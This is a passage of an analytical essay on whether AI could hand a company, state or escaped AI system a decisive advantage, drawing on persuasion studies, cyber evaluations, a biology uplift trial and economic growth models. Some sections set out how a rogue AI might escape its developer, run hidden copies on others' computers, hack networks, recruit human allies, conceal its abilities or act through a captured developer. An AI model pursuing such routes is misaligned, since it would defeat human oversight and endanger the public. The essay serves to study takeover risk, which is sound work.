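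Roggeveen's exception for an immediately decisive advantage is an important concession. He notes that coming first with the atomic bomb clearly mattered in the Second World War, and that coming second, third or fourth may have mattered less in the Cold War. In 1945 the United States was already fighting Japan and used the bomb within weeks of first testing it. It did not conquer anyone during the nuclear monopoly that followed. A short lead is therefore most dangerous when its holder is ready to use it at once, as a country already at war or an AI system that expected its developer to shut it down would be.

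### What adoption figures can show

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that rate, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%.

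Large companies are moving faster. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if companies had adopted AI but not yet reorganized their work around it. Competition could also have forced companies to pass the gains on to customers, in which case AI would be having a larger effect than profits show.

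Asking people whether they use generative AI also doesn't measure how much they use it. The original essay cites a study that found 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

These figures are good evidence that AI is not about to transform the whole economy at once, but they are almost no evidence about military or secret uses, which do not need many users. During the Second World War, about 9,000 people at Bletchley Park broke German codes and passed the results to a small number of British and American commanders. A survey of British firms would have found no trace of this, and wider use would have risked giving the secret away. The commanders still needed ships and aircraft to act on the results, so the size of a country's forces may limit a secret advantage in intelligence, but the number of companies using the technology does not.

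### Users who do not have to wait

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. The objection is strongest for people and systems that can use AI directly. A developer can use its own models for research without first persuading customers to change their habits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how, over about five years, the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from a chatbot, to using agents that write entire files. The company could rearrange its work without asking anyone else.

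An AI system that has escaped its developer's control needs even less cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need a hospital to change its procedures or a legislature to pass a law.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. Responding to the journalist Derek Thompson's discussion of whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they said that their economic argument depends on slow diffusion, while their safety argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They think defenders can keep up if governments invest in protecting schools, hospitals and power grids. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders, who know their own systems better,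 have used them effectively.

But defenders are often organisations that adopt technology slowly. A hacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to get approval for an update. Slow diffusion could therefore help an attacker, even as it prevents a company from earning much from the same model.

Direct use also has limits. A developer that automates its research still has to wait for chips and power stations, and an army still has to build its drones. The case for direct use is strongest for hacking and AI research, which happen mostly on computers, and weaker for plans that require an industrial economy, such as covering an ocean with sensors.

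### Losing power with no winner

There is another, much less reassuring way for nobody to hold a decisive advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system, company or government tried to take control.

They start by explaining why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. People have influence because they vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because others need them. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes and to staff their armies and offices. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, employers have less reason to pay people, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

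No one has to plan this. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have, and then stops checking the AI's decisions because checking is slow. Parents and employers spend less on training people for work that AI will soon do, so AI looks even better by comparison. Voters could try to stop the process, but companies that profit from it would have more and more money to spend on politics and the media.

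In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well on government payments or investments but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because a system could follow every instruction and still help one company beat another.

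Oil states provide a partial test. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and allow them little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it began discovering its largest oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. So good institutions can survive when a government has a source of money other than taxes. The test is only partial because Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, soldiers and engineers, and a country that had automated those jobs would not need them for that work.

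The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new jobs directing and supervising AI, which would let them keep some bargaining power.

Even if AI replaced nearly everyone, its owners might not keep the power that others had lost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push the owners, too, to hand over their decisions, since those who refused would lose to those who did not. This argument holds only while the owners have serious rivals. A single company or government that had beaten all the others could slow down and check what its systems were doing. The rapid spread of AI to competitors, which makes a decisive advantage less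 likely, would therefore make this kind of disempowerment more likely.

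## Whether intelligence becomes power for each holder

Most people who fear a decisive advantage, and most who want one, expect very intelligent AI to make someone powerful. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks they are confusing intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), he recalls defining intelligence broadly as the ability to achieve one's goals. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

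Patel argues that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it; physicists, for example, do not run the world. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority over many others. Developers mostly train their AI systems to do paid work such as coding, and Patel thinks success at that has little to do with power, though he does not deny that a system could seek power or have a politician's talents. He expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than one AI system to outthink everyone.

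One reader asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question matters because nearly everyone who competes for high office is already fairly clever, so cleverness may do little to separate the winners from the losers, even if nobody could win without it. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most, though nearly all of them are tall. Patel's examples show that intelligence is not enough to gain power among humans, but not what a mind far outside the human range would do.

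### Clever people and rich countries

To support his argument, Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ only weakly predicts their income, but a country's average IQ strongly predicts its prosperity. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

Jones's *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011) reports that, within a country, people who score 15 IQ points higher earn about 15% more. Between countries, a 15-point difference in average IQ goes with 150% higher productivity. Jones attributes the larger national effect to spillovers. He argues that intelligent people save more, which gives their country more capital, and that they cooperate better in experiments where the players meet repeatedly. He also argues that they can run delicate production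 processes that a single mistake would ruin, and that they tend to support policies that favour markets.

Patel reports this correctly, but the national figures are weak. They come from a dataset that the psychologist Richard Lynn, who called himself a "scientific racist", began publishing with Tatu Vanhanen in 2002. According to *Average IQ by Country* (Warne, 2026), the dataset relies on tiny, unrepresentative samples, and its compilers extrapolated scores for dozens of countries from their neighbours. Warne is not hostile to IQ testing. He works for a company that sells tests, and had urged scientists not to reject the whole dataset out of hand (Warne, 2022). Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University, says in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the dataset has no scientific merit. She has listed 174 studies that use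 it and persuaded journals to retract two of them.

Even perfectly accurate test scores would not show whether intelligence makes countries rich or wealth raises scores. Jones himself reviews evidence that lead, arsenic and poor nutrition lower children's scores, and rich countries usually have less of all three.

Some economists avoid Lynn's data by using international school tests in mathematics and science. Hanushek and Woessmann (2009), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, argue that the skills these tests measure cause growth. *Cognitive Skills, Schooling Attainment, and Schooling Resources* replies that the scores of children aged 9 to 15 are a poor measure of a nation's human capital. The figure for individuals may also be too low. The blog post *Hive Mind and Open Borders* points out that intelligence helps people get an education, so a study that holds education constant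 will miss part of intelligence's effect. The post's own estimate, without such controls, comes to nearly 3% per point, which would make a point worth about twice as much to a nation as to a person, rather than six times.

Another of Jones's results supports Patel more. *IQ in the Production Function* (Jones and Schneider, 2010) found that among immigrants in the United States, each extra point in their home country's average IQ predicted only about 1% higher wages. It estimated that the direct effect of such differences on workers' productivity explains about one sixth of global income inequality. The rest must come from other things, such as the machines, courts and colleagues around the worker. This result also uses the disputed scores, but there is evidence without them that a worker's surroundings matter, because people who move from a poor country to a rich one often earn several times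 as much for the same work. If AI is similar, the same system could accomplish far more for one owner than for another.

None of these economists measured power. Singapore is rich and its students do very well on international tests, but it cannot tell China what to do.

### A mind that is also a crowd

Several of Patel's readers replied that an AI system is not like one person, because it can copy itself and share what it learns. A commenter on the essay's EA Forum post imagined thousands of nearly identical copies that understood physics as well as a great physicist and people as well as Trump, all working towards the same goals.

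The reply undermines the comparison with a lone physicist. Copies could get many of the benefits that Jones attributes to clever societies, and a new copy would need no schooling. But copies may have different goals, and because they share the same flaws, they might all miss a mistake that one engineer in a human society would catch.

A crowd of AI copies has only its own cooperation. Trump's power comes from other people, and Trevithick's Britain had mine owners who bought engines, courts that enforced contracts and a navy that protected trade. The copies would have to persuade outsiders to cooperate, take over computers that outsiders rely on, or invent something that makes outsiders less necessary. Researchers have tested early versions of each approach.

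### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of persuasion. It is the current version of the paper that reported the charity result in June, and it covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, and compared the results with those of a neutral chat unrelated to politics.

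| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The best human experts could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had three weeks to prepare. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

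AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, they only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

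In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

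Controlling a government would take much more than this. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, and they risked at most a pound. An officer who joins a coup risks prison, and his colleagues may report him. The fading of the effect would matter less in a coup, which may need people's support for only a few days, than in ruling a country afterwards. An AI system could talk to the same people every day, but nobody knows whether repetition would sustain the effect.

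A persuader needs an audience too. A company with a popular chatbot already has one, whereas an escaped AI system must reach people through accounts that someone can close. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that whoever supplies the models could gain power even if every political party had equal access to them, because the supplier could decide which positions the models argue for.

### Cyber operations

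Hacking does not require anyone's agreement. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute described its tests of an Anthropic model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. It estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

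Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the section with ordinary computers. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to the institute's post quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute does not know whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

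These simulations were easier than many real attacks. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can also break into a real technology company.

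An attacker who completely takes over a network can steal, spy and shut things down, but the people who work there do not have to obey. To keep an electricity company working on its behalf, the attacker would need the staff to keep coming to work, and once they knew about the attack they could disconnect the machines and restore their backups. Hacking comes much closer to control when the computers themselves do the valuable work, as in a data centre full of AI chips or an army of autonomous weapons. So hacking becomes a more useful route to power as its victims automate.

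### Laboratory work

A scientific discovery can change who holds power without anyone's consent, but someone has to turn it into a physical thing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners do this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

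Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with no benefit.

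AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells. It was much less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

AI models have improved greatly since the trial, so it is a poor guide to what beginners could do now. It is an even poorer guide to what could be done by trained biologists, whom a company or a state can employ. The trial is more relevant to an AI system that must find people to do its physical work, as in Bostrom's protein scenario. Such a system would need helpers with laboratory experience, good robots, or a procedure simple enough for a beginner to follow. If the helpers made a dangerous virus, the system could kill people with it but could make them obey only by threatening to use it.

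### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The tests cover one skill at a time, but a conqueror would combine several. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from history that modest advantages in several areas at once can be enough for takeover.

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. For his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532 and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, but by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian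 Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo thinks these men had better technology and more diplomatic skill than their opponents, but not an overwhelming advantage in either. He guesses that their diplomatic skill came from experience, since Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done and the Incas could not. On this view, an AI system would not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything to gain power.

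Critics replied that the conquests owed much to disease. Kokotajlo at first accepted this and limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. The timing of the epidemics partly supports him. Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor and gained allies before smallpox struck, though the epidemic then killed many of the capital's defenders. In Peru an epidemic came first. It had probably killed the previous emperor, whose sons fought a civil war over the succession that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Disease did not help Afonso, but he took ports and did not try to conquer whole empires.

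The conquistadors' technological advantage may also have been larger than Kokotajlo allows. Steel weapons, warhorses and ocean-going ships took thousands of years to develop in Europe and Asia, and neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had any of them. Successful expeditions are also easier to remember than failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that came to arrest Cortés, later led an expedition to Florida in which about 300 men marched inland in 1528 and only four survived.

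The local allies are harder for Kokotajlo to dismiss, because the Tlaxcalans and others had armies of their own. He argued in Grace's reading group that an AI system might find human allies too. But Cortés and Pizarro claimed to represent a large state when they approached theirs, an advantage an escaped system would not have. Kokotajlo himself says this claim may have been crucial in getting people to receive them. Patel could cite this in support of his view, since the conquerors relied on the authority of the Spanish king and then of the emperors they captured.

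Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso conquered with small groups but did not keep much of what they took. The power went to the states that could send more ships and appoint the next governor. The Spanish Crown removed Cortés as governor and in 1535 sent a viceroy to rule Mexico. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Afonso lost his post because of his enemies at home.

### A million copies

Suppose a rogue AI system, a company and a state each have a million copies of an AI that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, a million cost about $8.8 billion a year. That is about an eighth of OpenAI's reported annual run rate and about 0.1% of what the US government spends. The rogue system has no income, so it must earn or steal the money, or run its copies on other people's computers without the owners noticing.

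If an AI system, its developer and a nation each tried to acquire 100,000 armed drones, copies of the AI could design the drones and write their software equally well in all three cases.

To build armed drones, a rogue system would have to set up companies in other people's names, hire workers it never meets, and buy motors, batteries and explosives. Any supplier, bank or customs officer might ask who the customer is. The developer could borrow money and build a drone factory openly, but it could not legally keep a private air force. It would have to sell the drones to the government or hide them from its own staff. A nation could legally order the drones in secret and give them to soldiers who already follow its commands. It would still have to wait for the factories, and other nations might find out and build their own.

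| | Rogue AI system | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | What it can earn or steal in other people's names | Revenue, loans and investors | Taxes and borrowing |
| Legal standing | None | Can own property, sign contracts and sue | Makes the laws and can seize property |
| Armed force | None, unless it takes over someone else's weapons | Security guards, and police who answer to the state | Police and an army, and in nine countries nuclear weapons |
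| Public consent | None | Customers and staff, who can leave | Citizens who mostly accept its authority, though they may withdraw it |
| Secrecy | Loses everything if people find out | Can hide a project from outsiders, but not easily from its staff | Can punish leaks, but rival states spy on it |
| What it still lacks | Secure computers, and people or robots it can rely on | Soldiers, and a legal right to use force | Reliable control of the developer, and a defence against rivals' nuclear weapons |

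People disagree about whether a developer could keep a powerful AI system secret. Dario Amodei has said in an interview that everyone would know if a developer had "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on that interview, replies that a company might get such a system and hide it, or that the system might hide its own abilities.

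The state comes out best in the table, but much of what it has gives it power only over its own territory, which it already rules. The copies might help it more against a weak neighbour than against a nuclear power. The company has more to gain, because an expert workforce of a million would be many times larger than its present staff. But most of the copies would do work the company can already pay people to do, and none could give it the right to command soldiers.

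The table may understate the rogue system's power because it covers only a system that has left its developer. A system that stays can use its developer's resources, much as Cortés ruled for months through the emperor he had captured. It would have to do what its developer asked nearly all the time, and the developer would have little reason to look for the exceptions.

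## Whether a lead lasts long enough

Money, soldiers and a million expert copies give a holder an advantage only until its opponents have equally good AI. How long the holder needs depends on the plan. A rogue AI system might need only a few days to copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, but it would then have to survive while people hunted for it with AI almost as capable. A chief executive who had secretly made military software loyal to them would have to stay ahead of the auditors until the army had bought and installed the software, which could take years. A nation that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would probably need even longer, because it would have to build huge numbers of sensors and interceptors while the rival watched.

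The lead must also be over the right opponent. A developer far ahead of other developers still has no lead over a government that buys its models, unless it keeps a better model for itself.

A lead may also have to be large to be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A decisive advantage might require level 30 when everyone else is at level 15, because an AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm armies whose own AI is only slightly older. People who want to race seem to expect that, at some level, a lead of a single level will be enough to defeat everyone else.

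Suppose a new model can hack into most of the world's banks as they are now. If the banks have had the previous model for six months, they will already have used it to find and fix many of the same flaws. Tests of a new model against present-day defences, or against an undefended simulated network, therefore tend to overstate what it could do against opponents who also have AI.

### How followers keep up

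So far, the gaps between developers have been short. DeepSeek soon released a rival to OpenAI's o1, and the lead in Artificial Analysis's index has changed hands. But the index scores combine many kinds of task, so they could hide a much larger gap in hacking or weapons design. They also cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer that kept its best system for its own research could look level with its rivals when it was well ahead.

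Followers have several advantages. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to reach it. With only a customer account, a follower can use distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Followers can also learn what to try from a leader's announcements, as they did when OpenAI presented o1 with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation on a question.

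A state can also steal the model itself by copying the file of trained numbers that makes it work. Security specialists use a five-level scale, and a developer at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI*, people generally placed the AI companies at level two or three in July 2025. They thought a company was unlikely to reach level four or five through a quick fix of a few months. AI might later help the companies defend themselves, but it might help the thieves as much.

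Stealing the leader's model closes the gap at first, but the gap can open again. The thief needs chips to run the model, and it needs skilled people or the model itself to improve it. If the thief has a tenth as many chips as the leader, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, and its research will probably be slower. Theft is therefore most useful to a state that already has large data centres and good engineers, as China does.

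Theft would do much less to protect anyone from a misaligned AI. If the United States had trained a model with hidden goals and China stole it, neither country would have a lead, but both would rely on the same untrustworthy system. The spread of a technology usually makes it harder for one party to dominate, but here it would give the AI access to a second country's computers.

### When automated research widens a gap

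Before AI speeds up research, a developer that follows the same path as a rival but three months behind lacks three months' progress. If AI makes research four times as fast, the same delay amounts to a year of progress at the old pace, and if it makes research 100 times as fast, 25 years. The gap in ability grows even though the follower still reaches each point three months after the leader. When research slows again because good ideas or chips run short, the gap shrinks.

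Recursive self-improvement can make a short lead very valuable for a time, even if both developers' systems are equally good at improving themselves. But the lead will grow longer only if the leader has some advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same point. The leader might have more chips, keep an important method secret, or sabotage its rival.

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at twice the earlier rate, which suggests that the value of a lead has begun to rise. If all of the company's research had sped up this much, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the earlier rate. But the finding does not show that Anthropic is improving faster than its competitors, which also use AI for research and may have sped up just as much.

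Rapid self-improvement could give a nation a large enough lead to dominate its rivals, but it also gives the developer less time to check each new system before that system builds the next, which makes the AI harder to control. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that even very fast AI improvement might not give a nation a decisive advantage, because the nation might lose control of its AI systems.

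### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who described AI-enabled coups, considers how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Its economy would grow until everyone else's was tiny by comparison.

If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more workers. Growth would accelerate, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth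 significantly.

He illustrates the idea with a formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output. Suppose k is 0.001 and two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40. They grow at 6% and 4% a year at first, and then their paths separate:

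| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger economy's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first ten years, then by 24 in the next six. A government that judged the danger from its rival's share in year 10 would badly underestimate it. By year 15 the larger economy is growing at 60% a year, and shortly before year 17 the formula makes its output infinite. No real economy could do that, so the calculation applies only until growth reaches a physical limit. That limit would have to be very high for one country to outgrow the others. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years, and that with the best possible technology it might double in weeks.

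The formula treats each country as if it produced everything for itself. If the smaller countries trade freely with one another, they can grow as one large economy. The United States has about 25% of world output. If the rest of the world grew as one economy with the same value of k, the American share would fall to less than 5% by year 12. On this argument, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

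Davidson thinks the United States could come to outproduce all other countries combined by leading in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is 25%, so it cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be a little over 70%. Britain is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because it began with a very small share. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, it still produced only about 9% of world output in 1870, and it never came close to outproducing the other countries combined.

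A coalition would have an easier start, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. But its members would have to act together for years, and each might fear that some of the others would later outgrow it. If 51 equal partners in a world of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A similar fear divides Bostrom's conspirators. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they could not break. A single country would have less of this problem, because its government could stop a region from leaving.

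No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making machines for chip factories. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still outgrow the others, so threatening to stop trading might win it a favourable deal.

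The timing of the loss would matter greatly. In the example above, if both economies lost two thirds of their output at the start, the larger one would take 50 years to reach the point it would otherwise have reached in under 17. If they lost it in year 15, the delay would be just over three years. A country that planned to break off trade would therefore have a reason to wait until growth was very fast, but its trading partners could learn from it in the meantime.

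The objection Davidson himself finds most convincing is that others would copy the leader's technology. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technology that others had invented. He thinks AI companies would spread their technology in much the same way. An American developer would have plenty of artificial engineers, but most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. It could earn a great deal by having its AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American developers competed for this business, the German companies might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where people could take them apart and where the robots would build the next generation.

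To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take those customers. Davidson doubts that the government is currently coordinated enough to do this. He thinks an effort by the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries is more likely, because they already restrict sales of AI chips. A small group that had seized the government in a coup might also try, since it would care more about power than about making the country richer.

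In the 18th century Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning the export of textile machinery and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 having memorized the designs, and helped to build a successful mill in Rhode Island. Parliament ended the ban on emigration in 1824 and the restrictions on machinery in 1843. A government would find it even harder to protect a finished AI model, because a thief could copy it without having to memorize anything. But a developer that had replaced its engineers with AI would have few employees who could take its knowledge elsewhere.

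### Keeping the lead

Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead. Forethought points out that the country would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, which would let the others catch up. The leading country could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage.

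Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system's resources. Other countries would have strong reasons to claim their share first, though a country that arrived early might be able to keep the rest out. If a country had already reached 90% of world output by other means, it would only need to take new resources in proportion to its economy to keep that share.

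The essay deliberately leaves out war. When Sam Winter-Levy objected that nuclear weapons let a small economy resist a huge one, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also have much better technology and would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. That is possible, but then economic growth alone would not make the advantage decisive.

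### Whether a company could do it alone

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the whole world, including its own country. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, while lobbying the government and fighting attempts to break it up. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work, but hardly any factories.

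The leading company would have to build up its physical capital before a competitor caught up. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings, so the company could not just buy most of it. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build more of themselves, nine months before a competitor catches up. If they doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion by then. But he estimates that soon after AGI such equipment would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion.

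Davidson later decided that this was too pessimistic, because the company would have far better AI by the time its software stopped improving rapidly. He now thinks the most plausible version involves a lead of about six months, $250 billion of equipment, and a robot stock that doubles in the first month and faster after that, though he would still bet against it. Passing $400 trillion in that time would take between ten and eleven doublings, or one every 17 days on average.

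A company can more easily than a country refuse to sell anything that would help others copy its technology, because it decides as a single organisation, while a country contains many companies that want to make the sale. But a company has much less time, because it starts with a tiny share of the world's capital. It also needs its government not to intervene while it becomes an industrial power, and the calculation of how quickly it would have to grow doesn't explain why the government or anyone else would allow this.

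### Copying at human speed

In a reply to Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson overestimates how easily others could copy the leader's products. People would still take months or years to buy a new product, work out how it was made and set up their own production. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, the product would be obsolete long before anyone had copied it. Kokotajlo also argued that leaks and spying would become rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work and few humans would know anything worth stealing.

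Davidson answered that the people copying would have AI too. If AI makes designing a robot from scratch 100 times as fast, it should speed up designing one from a finished example at least as much. Davidson and Kokotajlo found that they had been imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that Germany could buy good AI from the United States or China, while Kokotajlo assumed that it had nothing close to the leader's AI.

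In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, a project six months behind the leader has not yet matched the best human researchers when the leader is already working at 100 times the old speed. Davidson conceded that if progress were that fast, Germany might well be unable to catch up. But he expects rapid software improvement to run out at some point. Germany could then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if building a new industrial economy took many more years, Germany would still have time to compete.

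Kokotajlo expects the factories to come sooner. He claims that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. At 100 times the usual speed, six months would bring 50 years of progress, and he thinks a country with weapons from 50 years in the future could defeat a much larger one. The coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 was only 20 to 30 years ahead. But the coalition already had its tanks and aircraft, while a country that has just designed a weapon must still build it, so Kokotajlo's argument depends on the speed of factories as well as research.

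Existing companies could also slow the leader down. ASML could refuse to cooperate unless it received a large share of the profits, and if the leader were only six months ahead, ASML could wait and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader might hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers and staff to change sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would achieve much, because such companies keep their most valuable knowledge on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He also thought that building rival machines from the suppliers' parts would take many months, which would use up the leader's lead.

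### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's formula has only one feedback, from output to growth. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND with several feedbacks to find out when an early lead fades and when it grows until a follower can no longer contest it. Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage, which does not mean that the richer side can force the poorer one to obey.

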